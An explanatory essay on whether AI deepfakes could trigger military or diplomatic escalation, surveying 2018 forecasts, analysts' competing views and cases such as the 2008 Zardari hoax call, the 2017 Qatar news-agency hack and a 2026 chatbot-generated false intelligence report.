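# Deepfakes and the Risk of Military or Diplomatic Crisis Escalation

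## How a fake could lead to escalation, and how the worry began

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that it appears to record something that did not happen. Since about 2018, security analysts have worried that a deepfake of a national leader, or of an attack, could cause escalation. Escalation is a step by one state, such as an alert, a mobilisation or a strike, that intensifies a conflict and invites a matching step from its rival. No war is known to have begun with a deepfake, so the evidence comes from near-misses, older forgeries that partly resemble deepfakes, and analysts' hypothetical scenarios. In a near-miss, false information moves a state toward using force or breaking off diplomatic relations, but someone catches the error in time.

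Making a convincing deepfake used to take some work. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a Brookings Institution policy brief, described a research system at Northwestern University called TREAD. A performer recorded a video of 15 to 20 minutes, and the researchers added a photograph of the target's face and a recording of the target's voice. After several hours of training, the system could turn anything the performer said on camera into a video of the target saying it. It used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces fakes and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real material. The generator adjusts after each failure, and the cycle repeats until neither network improves. Byman and colleagues thought that anyone with a reasonable background in machine learning and perhaps $10,000 of hardware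 could build something similar.

Much of the software for making deepfakes costs little or nothing, hides the user's identity and requires "no technical expertise", according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes. Political fakes are now routine. An invented news report of a coup in France spread widely in 2025. NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks for faked videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) exposed a fake video of US Vice President JD Vance asking for "another chance" and admitting that "things are bad". Vance really had asked for "another chance" at a summit.

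### The chain from forgery to escalation

To cause escalation, a fake has to get through six steps:

1. Someone makes it.
2. It reaches a person whose decision matters, or a public to whom that person answers.
3. They believe it.
4. They read it as an attack or a sign of hostile intent.
5. Their state takes a military or diplomatic step.
6. The rival state answers that step.

Most political deepfakes fail early on the path to escalation. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms appeared on a Ukrainian news website. Zelensky's office had warned of such a fake before the war and disowned this one immediately, and Ukrainian forces fought on. The Vance video would not have led to escalation even if every foreign government had believed it, because it threatened no one.

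Cheap tools raise the risk of escalation mainly by allowing more attempts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the six steps has an even chance of following from the one before. One attempt in 64 would then complete all six. If anyone could make the fake, the first step would be certain, but the odds would rise only to one in 32. A hundred independent attempts at those odds would have a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, however. Each exposed fake makes the next audience warier, while a crisis raises several of the odds together because frightened officials suspect more and wait less.

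A fake only has to be believed until someone acts on it, so the time available to check it matters as much as how realistic it is. Officials can call their counterparts on a hotline, which is a dedicated, authenticated channel between governments or militaries for use in a crisis. They can also look for provenance credentials, which are signed data attached to a file that record where it came from and how it was changed.

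Leaders have the least time to make decisions when nuclear forces are involved. Early warning systems are the satellites, radars and staff that detect and report an incoming missile attack. They give leaders the option of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. In 1983 the Soviet system malfunctioned and falsely reported a US attack. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, observed that such an error during a crisis might lead officials to order retaliation. A fake video on social media could affect how officers interpret an ambiguous alarm, even though it does not feed into a radar.

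### Four routes

A forger can try to deceive a leader directly. Imagine two neighbours with troops massed on their border after a bombing. At three in the morning, the president of one takes a call on her mobile phone. She recognises the voice of the other country's foreign minister, who says that the generals have seized power and will attack at dawn. She orders her air force to disperse and load its weapons. The other country sees the loading by satellite and starts the engines of its own aircraft. The Cipher Brief's *The Challenge of Deep Fakes* describes a more public version, in which a fake shows a world leader announcing a strike on an adversary. In either case, the forger has to fool the leader's staff, who can ring back, ask their intelligence services and look for the troop movements that a real attack would need.

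A forger can cause a crisis by angering the public, without fooling the government. Suppose a fake clip appears to show soldiers laughing as they burn a shrine across a disputed border. By evening a crowd has surrounded their country's embassy. The prime minister's advisers tell him the clip is false, but he still expels the ambassador, because his coalition would collapse within the week if he did nothing. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, judged a crisis of this kind more likely than a deepfake crisis between nuclear powers. It used the example of the 2012 attack on the US consulate in Benghazi, Libya, which it linked to protests over a video mocking the Prophet Muhammad. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the State Department's review board concluded that no protest had preceded the attack, although a crowd did scale the walls of the US embassy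 in Cairo that day.

False orders to subordinates bypass the leadership. An artillery captain who has lost contact with headquarters might receive a video on his phone in which his brigade commander tells him to shell a town across the ceasefire line. If he obeys, his government will have to explain an attack it never ordered, and its rival will have little reason to believe the explanation. The fake Zelensky video also gave a false order, in that case to surrender. Byman and colleagues listed orders to retreat or lay down arms among the likely uses of deepfakes, along with orders to launch chemical weapons that do not exist. Orders to give up weaken one army without provoking the other, so only some false orders carry a risk of escalation.

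The last route is a pretext, a false justification for an action that a government already wants to take, and it doesn't require any government to be deceived. Suppose a government has decided to seize an island. Its intelligence service produces footage of the island's garrison firing on fishing boats, and state television shows it the night before the landing. Byman and colleagues gave a precedent that did not involve AI. In 1939, SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a German radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany, which served to justify the invasion of Poland. Proving to such a government that the footage is fake would not change its decision to attack, which came before the deepfake. The deepfake affects at most the attack's timing and reception, though if it is exposed, the government can still lose allies and the support of its own soldiers. Outsiders may struggle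 to tell a pretext from an honest mistake. The same difficulty applies to the forged remarks of Qatar's emir in 2017, a non-AI fake that a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) linked to the new technology.

Forgeries can also do damage when nobody believes them. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get when people doubt real recordings because they know fakes exist. A government whose troops were filmed committing a massacre can call the film a deepfake. The same doubt can undermine honest messages. If a president records a true statement that a missile launch was an accident, the rival's staff may lose critical minutes wondering whether the recording is real. Byman and colleagues pointed out that soldiers who are told to distrust their leaders' messages may likewise ignore genuine orders.

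### What analysts forecast in 2018

The word "deepfake" came into use in late 2017, when Reddit users began to share pornographic videos with swapped faces. Within months, in February 2018, Aviv Ovadya, a technologist at the University of Michigan, described "diplomacy manipulation" to BuzzFeed News, in an interview reposted as Transcend's *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis*. In his hypothetical example, someone feeds an algorithm hundreds of hours of footage of Donald Trump or Kim Jong Un and gets back a clip of the leader declaring nuclear or biological war. The clip need only be "good enough" to provoke a reckless response and so set off a conflict. Ovadya was more concerned about democracy and about what happens to a public that believes nothing, or believes lies, which are the main subjects of his *What's Worse Than Fake News?*

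People could fake news of a war without AI. Global News' *Despite dramatic faked BBC video, there wasn't a nuclear war this week* described a false bulletin from the same year, in which an actor playing a BBC newsreader reported a naval clash off Latvia that escalated to a nuclear exchange.

Later that February, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a broad survey of threats over the next five years. A single sentence described a scenario of highly realistic videos of state leaders "seeming to make inflammatory comments they never actually made". The survey listed this as a threat to political debate and did not discuss how it might lead to a military response. It presented its scenarios as illustrations, not definite forecasts. It covered only deliberate misuse,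 so it left out conflicts that spiral out of control through ever-faster autonomous weapons. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote that authentication still had an edge over forgery in 2018, but that high-quality fakes might end the assumption that "seeing is believing" and make true allegations easier to deny.

Geist and Lohn's paper, which looked ahead to 2040, was published in April 2018 by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation that had held three workshops on AI and nuclear security the year before. Geist and Lohn worried about a commander who relies on an AI adviser when deciding whether to escalate. An enemy could hack the adviser, corrupt its training data, or manipulate what it observes. To manipulate what it observes, they suggested, the enemy might move its forces in a chosen pattern or issue statements in a chosen sequence. Those statements would be real government announcements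 made to mislead a machine, so the danger only partly overlaps with deepfakes. The adviser could also wrongly see no threat. An attacker might strike first because it thinks it has found a pattern of launches that the adviser will classify as safe. Defense One's news account, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, ended with the reporter's own claim, not RAND's, that fake news combined with AI "just might bring about World War III".

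Writers often cite a third report for the idea that a deepfake could start a war: *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre, Gregory Allen and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its web text, dated 10 July 2018, does not work through a case in which a fake pushes states into conflict. The report said that forged audio and video still looked and sounded wrong to untrained people but were "likely less than five years away" from fooling them. Elsewhere it said that forgeries might fool expert examiners and detection systems within "a few years".

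The section "The End of Truth" argued that recordings could stop serving as proof, and used the Watergate scandal to show what would be lost. President Richard Nixon kept enough Senate support to stay in office through two years of investigative reporting, and lost it only when a tape revealed that he had condoned a cover-up. The paper mentioned "orders spoofing" in passing, as one aim of automated messages tailored to deceive particular public employees. The closest thing to a diplomatic scenario was Scharre's comment outside the paper, to a reporter for Axios' *The U.S. is unprepared for the AI future* (2018), that deepfakes could be used to derail diplomacy.

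### Which forecasts came true

The forecasts about quality have held up best. The law firm Hogan Lovells, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, says listeners can mistake AI voices for real speakers 80 per cent of the time. This supports the CNAS prediction about untrained people, at least for sound, though a figure published in 2026 cannot show that forgers met the July 2023 deadline. The forecast about experts is harder to judge. In 2023, Byman and colleagues found that some detection methods worked well, but expected forgers to retrain their systems against each new detector. The one-sentence scenario from Brundage and colleagues came true within the five years it covered, when a fake video of Zelensky appeared in March 2022. That video was also a failed attempt to spoof orders on a national scale.

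The "end of truth" has arrived only in part. In CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, from autumn 2026, a cybersecurity expert said, "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." That is one practitioner's impression, and fact-checkers still settle many cases within days. But that would be too slow for a leader with an hour to decide.

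Ovadya's scenario has not happened. No forged declaration of war is known to have provoked a military response, from a nuclear power or anyone else. RAND's forecast covers another 14 years.

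## Three views of the danger

Analysts who write about deepfakes and war disagree more about how governments behave than about the technology. Some fear that a fake will reach a leader during a crisis, when there is little time to check it. Sceptics expect officials to check the video or recording and discover that it is fake. Others worry less about any single fake than about rivals no longer believing true messages.

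### A sudden crisis

Erin Dumbacher's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, argues that deepfakes could set off a sudden crisis. Dumbacher is a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. She accepts that the United States intends to keep a human in charge of any nuclear launch, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle, but she worries that a deepfake could mislead that person.

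US law lets a president order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, even if the other side has not attacked. A US intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it. The United States and Russia both keep forces ready to launch on warning, so a president who hears that missiles are coming has only minutes to judge whether the report is true. To check it, officials may look at satellite data on known military sites, but also at foreign leaders' recent statements, foreign news and social media, where deepfakes circulate. Officers, civil servants and political appointees then decide what to tell their superiors and how to present it. Deepfakes can also reach a president directly. Dumbacher points out that Donald Trump sees them on his phone and sometimes reposts them, and she thinks that misleading a president for even a few minutes could be disastrous.

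In some of Dumbacher's examples, a president who has just watched a deepfake mistakes a real Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or Chinese live-fire drills for an assault on a US ally. She also fears that AI inside the warning system could make errors even if nobody forged anything. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so engineers would have to train such software on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data, and it might report an attack that was not happening.

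She begins with the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite system reported the launch of one US missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations were already very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that month and killed all 269 people aboard. Petrov reported a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had picked up nothing. He also admitted he had not been certain. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

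The comparison with deepfakes only partly works. Petrov faced a faulty machine, and nobody was trying to fool him. A fake video would not have answered any of his three objections, since it could not add missiles to the count or make them appear on radar. But an officer today could have evidence that Petrov lacked. If missiles really left their silos in Montana, people nearby would probably post videos within minutes, so the lack of any videos would suggest a false alarm. A forger could take away that reassurance by posting a few fake clips of missiles launching.

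A forger would need very good timing, or a lot of luck, to have a fake circulating during a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system produces one serious false alarm every 20 years, and that a convincing fake of an attack is circulating on one day in 100. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide about once in 2,000 years. But fakes cluster in crises. If one were circulating on half the days of a crisis, a false alarm during that crisis would have a 50% chance of coinciding with it. A forger could also wait for an announced missile test, although the rival's officers would know from the announcement to expect a launch.

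Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, puts less emphasis on a single well-timed clip. In March 2026 he published three hypothetical scenarios, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) listed as a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, wrote that AI does its damage in these scenarios by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and disrupting the signals nuclear states use to show their intentions. Lin also stresses volume in his essay, partly reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026). Deepfakes, invented eyewitness accounts and altered satellite data flood analysts with plausible false leads, none of which they can safely ignore.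 A fake can therefore contribute to a mistake without convincing anyone, because it uses up analysts' time.

In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders responded by putting aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians still argue about how dangerous the episode was. A forger could exploit such an exercise because real evidence of it already looks like preparation for war.

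A modern case might go as follows (the details are invented, not Lin's). NATO sends troops and bombers to the Baltic for a planned exercise. A fake recording appears in which an American general tells his staff that the exercise is cover for an attack. Russian analysts doubt it, but they also have doctored satellite images and forty supposed sightings of warheads to examine, and the bombers really are where the general says they are. Before the analysts finish, their commander disperses his mobile missile launchers as a precaution. NATO sees the launchers move and puts more bombers on alert, even though nobody on either side has believed the recording.

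By October 2026, Lin was describing a danger that does not depend on forgery. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argued that current AI could trigger a nuclear war without malice by overwhelming leaders with information, magnifying their psychological blind spots and speeding up escalation.

There is little direct evidence that fakes sway military decisions. Lin's essay claims that synthetic content often affects early assessments more than traditional intelligence does, but no known nuclear crisis confirms this. In late 2025 NATO hosted an experiment in which Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, inserted deepfakes into realistic military scenarios. The company found that even seasoned planners were susceptible, according to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort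 Conflicts*. Reality Defender had a commercial interest in that result, and planners who misjudge a clip in an exercise would not necessarily order a strike because of one.

Militaries do not rely on video to detect missiles, which is the best reply to Dumbacher and Lin. Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missile in flight, so a military can check a false report from one against the other. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The public waited 38 minutes for a correction, but the US military confirmed within a few minutes that there had been no launch, and it did not retaliate. The warning was a human error, not a deepfake, but it came from an official source and was more believable than most fakes.

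A US president may also have more than half an hour to decide. Dumbacher herself notes that US policy allows a president to wait until a weapon has landed, and that the United States could still strike back. North Korea has more reason to hurry, because it has far fewer sensors for checking a rumour and might lose its much smaller arsenal in a single attack.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, by the strategist Peter W. Singer in AI Frontiers, offers another reply, arguing that leaders keep nuclear decisions for themselves and militaries are not handing them to AI. This eases the fear of machines launching missiles but does not address Dumbacher's worry about a human with sole authority and bad information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warned that AI in sensors, intelligence and even conventional weapons could give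 leaders false confidence in what they know.

### Other sources and time to check

Sceptics point out that governments have better ways to check a video than ordinary viewers do. Officials can compare a video of a rival's mobilisation with satellite images and intercepted messages, and look for the trains, fuel and field hospitals that a real mobilisation would move. Most diplomatic crises last for days or weeks, which is usually long enough to notice that these are missing.

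An incident on 22 May 2023 supports them. An AI-generated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, causing confusion and a brief fall in US share prices, but the harm was nominal, according to *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Although the picture appeared to show an attack beside the military headquarters of a nuclear power, only traders are known to have acted on it. But it was unusually easy to disprove, since thousands of people work in the building. A fake set on a remote border would be harder to check.

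The War on the Rocks commentary describes violence around an embassy as more likely than a nuclear crisis. That fits this view, because a crowd has no satellites or official contacts with which to check a report. The 1979 attack on the US embassy in Islamabad is a better precedent than Benghazi. After gunmen seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca that November, a false report spread that the United States was responsible. A crowd in Islamabad burned down the embassy, and two Americans and two Pakistani employees died. The rumour led to this violence without a forged picture, but it did not lead to war. Within months the two governments were working together against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

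Todd Helmus's RAND primer, *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (2022), says very little about crises between states. The four main dangers it lists are that fakes could influence elections, deepen social divisions, weaken trust in institutions and undermine journalism. The omission of war between states gives the sceptics only slight support, because Helmus was writing a general introduction and did not try to estimate that risk.

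Byman and colleagues expected forgers to falsify military orders, confuse soldiers and the public, and make wars and uprisings look legitimate, though they thought such tactics would often fail. False orders and confusion are mostly tools for a war that has already begun, and a fake that justifies a war helps someone who has already chosen to fight. So none of their main examples is a fake that tricks a peaceful government into attacking. But they also observed that almost any party to a conflict can now make realistic fakes of its opponents' leaders. That includes small armed groups, some of which might want two states to fight each other.

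In *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Wilde (2025) argued for strengthening institutional backstops against deepfakes rather than digital ones. In a crisis, an institutional backstop might be an official whose job is to ask where a recording came from, and who can delay a decision until someone answers.

The hardest case for the sceptics involves an intelligence report written with the help of AI, rather than a deepfake. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the report circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to CNN's account, as summarised by Menon (2026) in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against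 China*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to help write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence.

US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the chatbot's mistake. One source said the report had "almost started a war", according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Pentagon responded that it was committed to rigorous verification, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de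 Inteligencia* (2026).

If CNN's anonymous sources are right, this was a near-miss. It was caused by an AI error rather than a forger, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. The incident still weakens the sceptics' case. The United States has some of the best intelligence in the world, and nobody involved faced a half-hour deadline, yet checks caught the false claim only at the last moment, when aircraft were already in the air. The claim had also become more convincing by the time it reached commanders, because it arrived as an ordinary intelligence report. A deepfake that misled one analyst could gain credibility in the same way.

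### Lasting doubt

Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, gave a warning in August 2026 that *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reported for Defense One. The analyst who wrote the false report worked at his command, and CNN revealed the incident a month after the warning. Officials described the information environment in which all messages arrive, true or false, as "much less transparent" than in the past and said that AI would make it worse. Tucker did not name the officials who made several of the strongest statements.

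The argument from lasting doubt is that deepfakes erode trust between states before a crisis begins. Rival states avoid some wars by truthfully telling each other that an exercise is only an exercise, a missile went astray, or a militia acted without orders. As fakes become common, these messages become less convincing. Dumbacher touches on a related problem inside governments, where leaders may trust what they see on their own devices more than an intelligence assessment, even when the assessment is right.

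A calculation shows how doubt weakens a true warning. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its neighbour is preparing to attack, and then sees footage of missile trucks leaving their base. If such footage would appear in nine out of ten real preparations, but in only one out of ten cases where no attack was coming, the government should now put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent. If easily made fakes mean that similar footage appears in six out of ten cases where no attack is coming, the same video should raise its estimate only to 60 per cent. Even if the video is genuine, the government then has less reason to evacuate civilians or open talks.

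Reassurances can fail too. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from a US submarine, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. No forgery was involved in this near-miss, but if the crew had received the notice and dismissed it as fake, they would have been just as badly informed.

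But lasting doubt can also make a sudden crisis less likely. It makes forged footage less persuasive, along with true footage, and officers who distrust every video are less likely to start a war over one. The danger is greatest when people doubt selectively, for example if frightened officers believed every threat but no reassurance.

States can also restrain themselves without trusting each other. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it publicly. Pakistan called the explanation inadequate and demanded a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate. The missile had carried no warhead and killed nobody, and no more missiles followed, which probably mattered more to Pakistan than India's explanation.

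### What divides the three views

Dumbacher worries about the president's phone because the president can see a clip there without an analyst checking it first. Sceptics rely on staff to catch a fake, but in the case of the Chinese ship, a staff member introduced the error and then made it look official. Staff are a protection only if someone asks where a claim came from before passing it on.

The danger depends partly on whether people act before a fake is refuted. A leader might launch missiles within half an hour, a crowd can gather by evening, and a government may take days to expel an ambassador. A correction that takes three hours would be early enough to prevent the expulsion, might be too late to stop a crowd from attacking the embassy, and would be useless in a nuclear alert. Those who worry about lasting doubt would add that even a prompt correction does not undo all the harm, because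 it reminds people that the next video may be fake.

*Does other evidence seem to confirm it?* A second source helps only if it does not repeat the first and the same forger could not have made it. Forty eyewitness accounts from one forger are no stronger evidence than one. A radar track is much better evidence because it depends on different equipment and people. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case had both public and classified material, which may have looked like two sources in agreement, but the claim that the cargo was nuclear was a single mistaken inference.

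*Intimidation without deception.* In October 2022 Russian officials claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the claim. Drollette summarised an argument by Polina Sinovets that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to spread the story and so justify a possible nuclear strike in advance. In her account, he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while Russia withdrew 20,000 to 30,000 troops from southern Kherson. If she is right, the story could intimidate Western leaders who didn't believe it, as long as they feared what Putin might do on that pretext.

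## What forged messages have done in real crises

A hoax phone call to Pakistan's president in 2008 brought a state closer to using force than any deepfake is known to have done. The caller had no AI and apparently just claimed to be a foreign minister. Forgers now have far better tools, but the AI fakes that have come to light have done less damage to relations between states than two older forgeries, that call and a hacked news website in Qatar.

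### Older forgeries

On 26 November 2008 gunmen attacked Mumbai and killed 171 people over three days. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. Late on 28 November a man introducing himself as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. The staff were supposed to write down the caller's number and message, consult the foreign ministry and the high commission (the embassy), and then ring back. According to Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story a week later, senior aides skipped these steps because of the tension over Mumbai and put the call through. Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved immediately against those behind the attacks.

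Many in the president's office concluded that India was preparing for war. The prime minister hurried back to the capital, and the air force went to its highest alert. On Saturday morning, fighter jets carrying live ammunition patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi. That afternoon, security officials told journalists that the next 24 to 48 hours would be critical, and one said Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border.

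Pakistani officials also phoned Washington, which led to the correction. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, called the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had threatened Pakistan. He replied that he had not spoken to Zardari, only to Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, who was visiting Delhi. Qureshi publicly confirmed on Saturday that their conversation had been cordial, and calm returned that evening, about 24 hours after the hoax. Zardari's staff could have learned of the cordial conversation much sooner by phoning Qureshi. Instead they sent the air force chief's plane to fetch him, although he had a seat on a flight home that evening.

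The 2008 hoax call to Pakistan's President Zardari was a near-miss that did not involve AI. Pakistan took a military step based on false information, but India is not known to have matched it. India's foreign secretary told the US ambassador on 29 November that "no one is mobilising", according to a leaked US cable described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*.

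People still disagree about where the call came from. Some Pakistani officials blamed someone inside India's foreign ministry, because the caller ID showed a Delhi number. Indian officials replied that nobody had called from the ministry and the caller ID could have been manipulated. A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that unnamed Pakistani investigators blamed Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Pakistan for the 2002 murder of the US journalist Daniel Pearl. In their account, Sheikh used a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card to ring Mukherjee's office, claiming to be Zardari. The Indian staff told him the minister would be in touch and began checking the call. The investigators thought the call from the Delhi number was part of that check. They said Sheikh then rang Zardari and Pakistan's army chief.

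A prisons official confirmed that Sheikh had phones and SIM cards in prison, but the army's spokesman did not believe he had reached the army chief. The timing is also odd. The investigators said they had solved the case within hours and that agents raided the prison on the morning of 29 November, but officials were still warning journalists about India that afternoon, and some still blamed the Indian ministry a week later.

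If the investigators were right, Sheikh tried much the same trick on three governments. India's staff offered to call back, US checks stopped him before he reached Rice, and only Pakistan's staff put him through. The leaked cables also support the claim that he tried to reach Rice, because they mention hoax calls to the State Department's operations centre.

India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, also accused Pakistan of leaking the story to draw attention away from its citizens' role in the attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax-call claim* (2008). In a statement quoted in The Financial Express' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008), he called it worrying that a neighbour might even consider acting on such a call. Pakistan had a reason to present itself as the threatened party, but a diplomat who knew about the phone exchanges told Reuters,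 in a story carried by RFE/RL, that Dawn's report was true.

An official's honest mistake could have made the crisis worse. On 1 December an Indian foreign ministry official told the US embassy that Mukherjee really had phoned Zardari. India's national security adviser denied it the same day, and the official corrected herself two days later. The ambassador suspected that she had been misled by talking points that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang. The jets had stopped flying by then, but if she had said the same thing during the alert, she would have been telling Washington that the threat was genuine.

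Impostors have reached many other leaders without causing a crisis. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists 20 successful hoax calls to senior politicians between 2003 and 2022. The Russian pranksters Vovan and Lexus made most of them. In March 2022 someone claiming to be an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a British government department, which forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence. The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, then held a video call with someone posing as Ukraine's prime minister. Britain blamed the Russian state, though the pranksters have denied ties to Russian intelligence.

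None of those 20 calls is known to have led to a military step. Pranksters usually want an embarrassing remark they can publish, whereas Zardari's caller made a threat two days after a massacre began. Walker attributed most of the security lapses to poor procedure and expected AI imitations to keep victims on the line longer.

#### Qatar, 2017

Early on 24 May 2017, false remarks attributed to Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, appeared on the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency. The remarks, which called Iran an "Islamic power" and praised Hamas, were in a report about a military ceremony he had actually attended. Later that morning they also appeared in a ticker under the agency's YouTube video of the ceremony, and similar material appeared on government Twitter accounts. The official website made the remarks believable without any faking of the emir's face or voice.

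Qatar says it sent alerts within 45 minutes saying the remarks were false, but Saudi state media kept broadcasting the remarks. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt immediately banned Qatari media. On 5 June they cut diplomatic relations with Qatar. They also closed their borders to Qatari traffic and ordered Qataris to leave.

CNN reported in June that US investigators suspected Russian hackers. In July the Washington Post blamed the UAE, in a story that also ran as The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*. Unnamed US intelligence officials told the Post that senior Emirati officials had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the hack. The US officials did not know whether the UAE had done the hacking itself or paid someone else, or whether its allies had taken part. The UAE's ambassador in Washington called the story false.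 So did Anwar Gargash, an Emirati minister, according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017). Qatar's attorney general said he had evidence that the hackers used iPhones from the countries imposing the blockade, but Qatar had not released the results of its investigation when the Post published its story.

The fake looks much more like a pretext than a cause, whoever planted it. The four governments had 12 days between Qatar's denial and the break in relations, plenty of time to check a quotation. Their 13 demands included closing the Qatari-funded broadcaster Al Jazeera and expelling people they called terrorists. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had already accused Qatar in 2013 of sheltering their dissidents, funding terrorists and using its media to destabilise them. Donald Trump's visit to Riyadh, which ended two days before the hack, may have mattered more than the emir's supposed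 remarks, and Trump indirectly took credit for the boycott on Twitter.

The fake may still have affected the timing of the blockade, and it gave Saudi television material to broadcast. Some officials in the four countries may have believed it for a while, but if the US intelligence officials were right, the UAE's leaders were not deceived. Exposing the forgery did not end the blockade, which lasted until a negotiated settlement in January 2021.

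#### The "dirty bomb" claims, 2022

Russia probably also used older methods to spread its claims in October 2022 that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb. Drollette wrote in an introduction in the Bulletin that Putin used deepfakes to promote the claims, but gave no example, and the detailed chronology in CSIS's *Six Days in October* does not include one. Antelava, in *Russia's disinformation dirty bomb and spy dramas in the Arctic*, traces the story to an article from the state news agency RIA Novosti. Russia's real defence minister then repeated it by phone to his US, British, French and Turkish counterparts. Western governments rejected the claims the same day, and Russia's urgent warnings ended on 28 October for reasons that remain unclear.

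### AI fakes

On 9 December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a video announcing a coup in France, first on TikTok and then on Facebook. AI-generated reporters said a colonel seemed to have taken power and demonstrators had gathered to support him. The video drew more than 12 million views. An African head of state believed it and messaged Emmanuel Macron to ask what was happening in France, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm*.

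Macron said Facebook had refused to take the video down because it did not break the company's rules. The teenager deleted it himself about a week after posting it, when French journalists began to contact him. He had learned to make AI videos from a course on YouTube, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025). He mainly wanted advertising money and earned seven euros, though he also said he had made the video "to scare people".

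A head of state believed the video, but no government is known to have moved toward force or a break in relations, so it was not a near-miss. He asked Macron, who was best placed to know the truth, and Macron's reply could correct the mistake even though the video stayed online for days.

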